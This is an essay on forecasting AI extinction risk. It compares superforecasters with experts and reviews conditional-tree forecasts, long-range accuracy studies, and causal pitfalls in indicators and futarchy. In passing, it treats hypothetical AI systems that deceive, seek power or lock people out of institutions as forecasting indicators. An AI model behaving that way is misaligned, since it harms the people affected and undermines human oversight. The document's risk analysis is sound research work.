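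| Median estimate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate and triples the experts'. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from about nine to six, and extending the deadline to 2200 reduces it to just over two. Some of the increase in the estimates may come from the wording, because the later questions were about human extinction from any cause.

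These figures also show how doubtful the superforecasters were about AGI. A person who put extinction at 0.225% overall, and at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. By 2026 superforecasters seem to have expected AGI much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. LEAP uses a different definition of AGI and different people, but superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower AI progress than experts do.

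The tournament's superforecasters therefore have good reason to raise their 2022 estimates, though to a level far below the concerned experts' 16.8%. If they became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would be about 1%. The rest of the gap depends on what they think a very capable AI system would do and whether people could stop it, and results on mathematics tests provide little evidence about either. The experts were also surprised by the speed of progress, so they too have reason to raise their estimates, but by a smaller factor.

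The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would again favour the experts' view of how fast AI is progressing, but it would not test either group's views on extinction.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon be another group to compare. In August 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten judged the best AI systems and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart, a much better result for AI than Abaluck's comparison had suggested. These systems are usually ordinary language models with extra software that guides them through a long research process. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway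 through the summer round, the same system had fallen to about fortieth, which shows how much luck affects a single tournament.

Their low cost could matter more than a small advantage in accuracy. A forecast from another company, FutureSearch, took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, forecasting both P(c) and P(U|c) for all 265 platform questions in the conditional-trees study would cost about $4,200, so someone could search the whole list for informative questions.

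The evidence for these AI forecasting systems comes mostly from questions about elections, conflicts and financial markets a few months ahead. The blog's author asked two of them how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, was, and got estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He supports the campaign for such a treaty and did not accept the estimates, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He admitted that this was "a bad look", because he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

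## Whether conditional forecasts can be trusted

A conditional forecast can mislead people if it is inaccurate or contradicts the forecaster's other probabilities. If the event happens, the forecaster may also react differently than the forecast implied. Readers may mistake a sign of danger for a cause of it and waste effort on preventing the sign.

### Answers that contradict each other

McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters they surveyed often struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts. Their answers implied that extinction and the indicator event together were more likely than extinction alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

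Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives a mass lockout by AI systems a 40% chance, and thinks a lockout would raise the risk to 5%. Each figure looks reasonable, but the lockout scenario alone then contributes a 2% risk of extinction (40% of 5%), twice the forecaster's total. This mistake is easy to make because the survey doesn't ask for the 2%, so forecasters see it only if they multiply the figures themselves.

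The survey's prompt to revise such answers appeared only once per question, and the researchers later contacted anyone whose answers still broke the rule. A prompt like this can make the numbers consistent, but it can't identify which one was wrong. The forecaster in the example could make any of these changes:

| Smallest change that works | Resulting POM |
|---|---|
| Raise the overall risk from 1% to 2% | 19% |
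| Lower the chance of a lockout from 40% to 20% | 29% |
| Lower the risk after a lockout from 5% to 2.5% | 16% |

All three changes leave no risk of extinction if the lockout does not happen, so someone who adjusts one number just until the warning disappears makes that claim, probably without noticing. The change also gives the question a very high score, far above the 3.55% that ranked administrative disempowerment first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions. Survey designers could catch this by also asking forecasters for the risk of extinction if the answer is "no".

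Training might prevent some of these errors. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. The training covered probability judgements in general, so the result does not show how much training would help with conditional forecasts. Consistency is also only a minimum standard, since two people can each be consistent while one puts the risk at 90% and the other at 0.001%.

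### Accuracy over decades

Most studies of forecasting accuracy cover periods of up to two years. McCaslin and colleagues cite a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question was open for 214 days. Open Philanthropy points out that a well-designed experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce results. Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible have relied on anecdotes, with each side citing the past predictions that support its view.

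The best evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which reports how forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 turned out. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers classed people as experts mainly by whether they had worked or written on the subject.

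| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear proliferation: forecasts above 50% that were false alarms | 23% | 45% |
| Border change: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Border change: forecasts above 50% that were false alarms | 24% | 27% |

The proliferation experts did better than the non-experts. They also did better than a simple rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as they did on proliferation.

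A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. On the 25-year proliferation questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The best score on the border questions was 0.86, for the five-year ones. The paper suggests the scores were high partly because most questions were easy and partly because the forecasters were unusually good.

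This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it has little bearing on extinction from AI. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly but do sometimes change, which Tetlock and colleagues describe as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI, by contrast, is changing fast, and human extinction has never happened. The period from 2023 to 2100 is also about three times as long.

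The study's closest parallel to extinction is nuclear war, which the 1997 group forecast for the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and non-experts gave it 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. Until a disaster happens, whoever gives it the lowest probability will look the most skilful. If nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

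The experts' better record also did not settle the longer-range question. The experts put the chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years at 40%, and the non-experts put it at 42%. People who expected more countries to get nuclear weapons did not give a noticeably higher chance of nuclear war, although proliferation seems an obvious indicator of it. Their estimates were much more closely related to whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile. People's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI may likewise depend more on a general theory of what AI will do than on the events they expect by 2030.

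Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower long-range figures than this formula implies. The formula assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong for any particular country. But anyone forecasting an indicator for 2030, 2050 and 2070 could make the same mistake.

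### Accuracy of conditional forecasts

Those forecasts were all unconditional, and much less is known about conditional ones. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people make conditional forecasts accurately or how best to ask for them. They often found the task hard themselves.

Some evidence from outside forecasting is encouraging. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Sometimes they gave a probability directly, and sometimes they considered a related event, gave probabilities for each way it might have turned out, and let a formula combine them. The second method gave answers that were more accurate and changed less when students retook the test. However, these questions had known answers and the students could draw on facts they had already learned,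 while forecasters asked about extinction after an AI lockout have no comparable facts.

A tournament on the 2020 US election asked for conditional forecasts of real events. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* concludes that its questions were not a good test of the method. Economic growth, for example, may depend little on which party is in power, so even a perfect forecaster would give nearly the same figure for both results. Only one candidate could win, so nobody could score the forecasts that assumed the other would.

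Sport avoids most of these problems. McCaslin and colleagues mention that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a conditional-trees experiment on baseball games, but it does not appear to have published any results. Baseball suits this kind of test because a season has thousands of games. Out of 200 forecasts of the form "if the home team leads after five innings, it has an 80% chance of winning", perhaps 100 conditions would come true, and if the forecasts were accurate, the home team would win about 80 of those games. Good results would show that people can forecast conditionally when they have decades of statistics to rely on, but would be weaker evidence that they can do so without any.

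### Whether people update as they said they would

Value of information depends on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own estimates. The superforecaster with the 25% score said that administrative disempowerment by 2030 would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. Because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, must average to the present one, the estimate should halve, to about 0.05%, if the event does not happen. The survey did not ask for this second figure, so the superforecaster may not know that their answers imply it.

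The fall should also be gradual. If the event is equally likely at any time in the period, the estimate should be about 0.075% halfway through, because half of the chance of disempowerment has passed. Nothing happens on any particular day to prompt the forecaster to lower the estimate, since a quiet month doesn't make headlines the way a bank freezing a million accounts would.

Experiments suggest that people don't update exactly as they say they will. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared how likely people judged an event to be after supposing that another event had happened and after learning that it had. In three experiments, supposing had less effect than learning. If this also applies to extinction, real events will change forecasters' minds more than their survey answers imply, and the study's scores are too low. But these experiments tested ordinary judgements, and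 nobody has shown the same effect in forecasts made years in advance about an improbable disaster.

When an event happens, people also learn its details. A forecaster who said 10% if a lockout happened was averaging over every kind of lockout they could imagine. If the actual lockout affects 120 people in Nauru, the forecaster can reasonably leave the estimate at 0.1%. In a simple comparison, though, it would look as if they had failed to update as they said they would.

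McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, and comparing their new estimates of extinction risk with those the tree had predicted. This would be worth doing, but several things limit what it could show.

The predicted changes are small compared with the changes that other things cause in people's estimates. One superforecaster moved from 0.1% to 0.4% between surveys, before any of the questions had resolved. That rise is six times as large as the fall that the superforecaster with the 25% score should make by 2030. If someone's estimate is 0.3% in 2031, researchers won't know whether they ignored the indicator or took it into account along with ten other pieces of news. Researchers could ask what the estimate would have been if the indicator had resolved the other way, but that question is also hypothetical.

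The indicators are also correlated. Rapid AI progress would make high revenue, deceptive systems and widespread lockouts all more likely, so one surprise about the pace of progress could decide several answers at once. If the results had an average correlation of 0.5, the seven carefully rated interview questions for 2030 would give about as much evidence as 1.75 independent ones, because 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75. Adding forecasters would help less than one might expect, since they would all be reacting to the same few events.

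Most importantly, the survey could not show whether the conditional forecasts were right. If a superforecaster's estimate fell to exactly 0.05%, as they had predicted, they would have forecast their own behaviour perfectly even if the true risk was 20%.

People also have ways to avoid updating. In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. An event may be harder to dismiss than an argument, but a sceptic can still say the resolver read the question too loosely, and a worried expert can say the danger has only been delayed. Tetlock and colleagues propose "reputational bets" to discourage this. Opposing schools of thought would agree in advance how much each should change its view after a given result, and a public scorecard would record whether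 they did. The published conditional forecasts could serve as the terms of such bets if participants agreed to put their names to them.

### Signs and causes

Even an accurate conditional forecast does not say what would happen if somebody prevented the event. Two events can occur together because a third causes both. Here is a made-up example in which the common cause is a rush to put AI into use:

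| | AI rushed into use | AI introduced carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a mass lockout in it | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction in it | 3% | 0.5% |

Within each world, the lockout has no effect on extinction. The overall risk of extinction is 1.25%. A lockout would raise the estimate to 2.2%, because it would be evidence that AI had been rushed into use, and the absence of one would lower it to about 0.98%. Whether a lockout occurs therefore works well as a forecasting question.

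Suppose a government passes a law that makes lockouts impossible and changes nothing else. The risk will stay at 1.25%, though a minister who reads the conditional forecasts as a guide to policy will expect it to fall to 0.98%. Preventing the rush would lower the risk to 0.5%. Judea Pearl writes the risk when people observe that the event has not happened as P(U|not c), here 0.98%, and the risk when somebody stops it from happening as P(U|do(not c)), here 1.25%. McCaslin and colleagues asked only for forecasts of the first kind.

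The two can also be equal. If lockouts helped cause extinction, for example by leaving people unable to organise against a dangerous system, preventing them would reduce the risk. The study's forecasts are compatible with either explanation.

Some people who use conditional questions think they still help with decisions. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought introduced a set of them on Metaculus, arguing that every decision involves an implicit conditional forecast, such as how much money an investment will make. She accepted that cause and effect are hard to separate, but said the comparisons still give information about a decision's impact. That is reasonable if little else differs between the cases being compared, but risky when the conditions that lead to the decision also affect the result.

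FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the instructions for a commercial forecasting tool, separates conditional forecasts about how the world might turn out from forecasts about choices the user controls, such as how much to fund a project. The tool makes the first kind. For the second, the company offers a different function that forecasts the result of each option. According to the instructions, if the two conditional forecasts are nearly identical, the condition does not bear on the outcome. This can be wrong when two effects cancel out, as they might after a warning shot that both reveals danger and prompts governments to act.

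### Decisions based on conditional markets

The same problem affects proposals to make decisions with prediction markets. Under futarchy, which Robin Hanson proposed, people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and on what will happen if it does not. The government then picks the option with the better forecast, and the market cancels all bets about the other.

Suppose a government is considering a pause in AI development and has secret evidence about the danger. In this made-up example, a pause always halves the risk of catastrophe:

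| Secret evidence | Chance | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Reassuring | 80% | 0.5% | 1% |

If traders expect the government to pause AI development only when the evidence is alarming, they might price the risk of catastrophe at 5% with a pause and 1% without one. Pausing would then look five times as dangerous as carrying on. The traders' forecasts could be correct, but it would be a mistake to decide against a pause because of them, since the higher risk reflects the alarming evidence rather than any effect of the pause.

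One reply is that the government should publish its evidence before trading starts. If the evidence is alarming, traders can compare 5% with 10% and see that the pause helps. But this works only if the decision no longer depends on anything the traders don't know.

Another reply is to make some decisions at random and pay out only on those. A coin toss doesn't depend on secret evidence, so traders would price the risk at 1.4% with a pause and 2.8% without one, correctly showing that the pause halves it. But few governments would decide by coin toss whether to pause AI development. If a government did so only rarely, the market would cancel nearly every bet, and traders would have little reason to do careful research.

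Neither reply helps much with the indicators in the conditional trees, because most of them are not decisions that one government could make at random or publish its reasons for. To guide policy, forecasters would have to answer a different question, such as how much the risk would fall if a law gave everyone a quick appeal against an AI system's decision.

### Indicators as targets

An indicator can also stop working once people in power try to control it. In the example of the rush to use AI, the law against lockouts makes the answer "no" in both worlds but leaves the danger unchanged. A forecaster who still relies on the old figures will lower their estimate from 1.25% to 0.98%, although the "no" no longer gives any information about the danger.

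A partial ban could be more misleading, because organisations may find ways to satisfy the wording. The question about administrative disempowerment counts lockouts that AI systems are responsible for. A bank could have an employee approve every account freeze its software recommends, one every few seconds, and then say a person was responsible. A company trying to avoid a "yes" on power-seeking could restrict a dangerous model without formally disabling it. The worst-run organisations would have the strongest reason to avoid a bad result on paper, so a "no" could become more common where the risk was highest.

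Some targets would be worth having anyway. If banks avoided lockouts by setting up appeals that worked, society would get better at correcting its mistakes, which might reduce other dangers too. A regulator could also keep a few indicators only for monitoring, with no penalties attached. Before turning an indicator into a rule, it would help to ask forecasters whether their estimate would still fall if the rule itself caused the "no".

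### Conditional forecasts as descriptions of what people think

Molly Hickman, who worked on the conditional-trees study, describes a ladder of predictability in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on her joint work with Rajashree Agrawal. Things like the weather are at the top, because science can model them. Elections are in the middle, because people have enough experience with them for an average of many forecasts to be useful. New technologies are at the bottom, because experts disagree about how they will affect the world as well as about the probabilities. Hickman argues that for questions like these, conditional forecasts can show what an expert thinks is going on and let other people examine it.

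In the essay's example, Arjun thinks of "institutional competence" as one thing, so two questions about how governments will handle different crises seem redundant to him. Bernice thinks governments can be good at one kind of crisis and bad at another, so she needs both questions. If they only compared their final probabilities, they would never discover this difference. Hickman suggests that they forecast on each other's trees. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how the events are related. One of them may also find an event in the other's tree that they had never considered.

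The superforecaster with the 25% score shows how this could help. Other forecasters can ask why administrative disempowerment by 2030 accounts for half of this person's estimate of extinction risk, a question the 0.1% estimate alone would not have raised. Perhaps the superforecaster thinks a dangerous system would need to control institutions first, or perhaps they chose their figures without noticing what they implied. Either answer would be useful, and forecasters could get it without waiting until 2100.

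This defence requires the forecasts to describe what the forecaster really believes, even if they turn out to be inaccurate. The evidence for that is mixed. The same superforecaster had scored the question far lower two months earlier, and the group's quick ratings of the 2030 questions barely agreed with its careful ones. People may therefore have made up some of these "models" when a researcher asked for a number. Hickman might not see this as a failure, since she counts a change of mind during the exercise as useful information in her essay. But if a forecaster would draw a different tree next month, a policymaker should treat the tree as notes from a conversation and ask to see the later version too.
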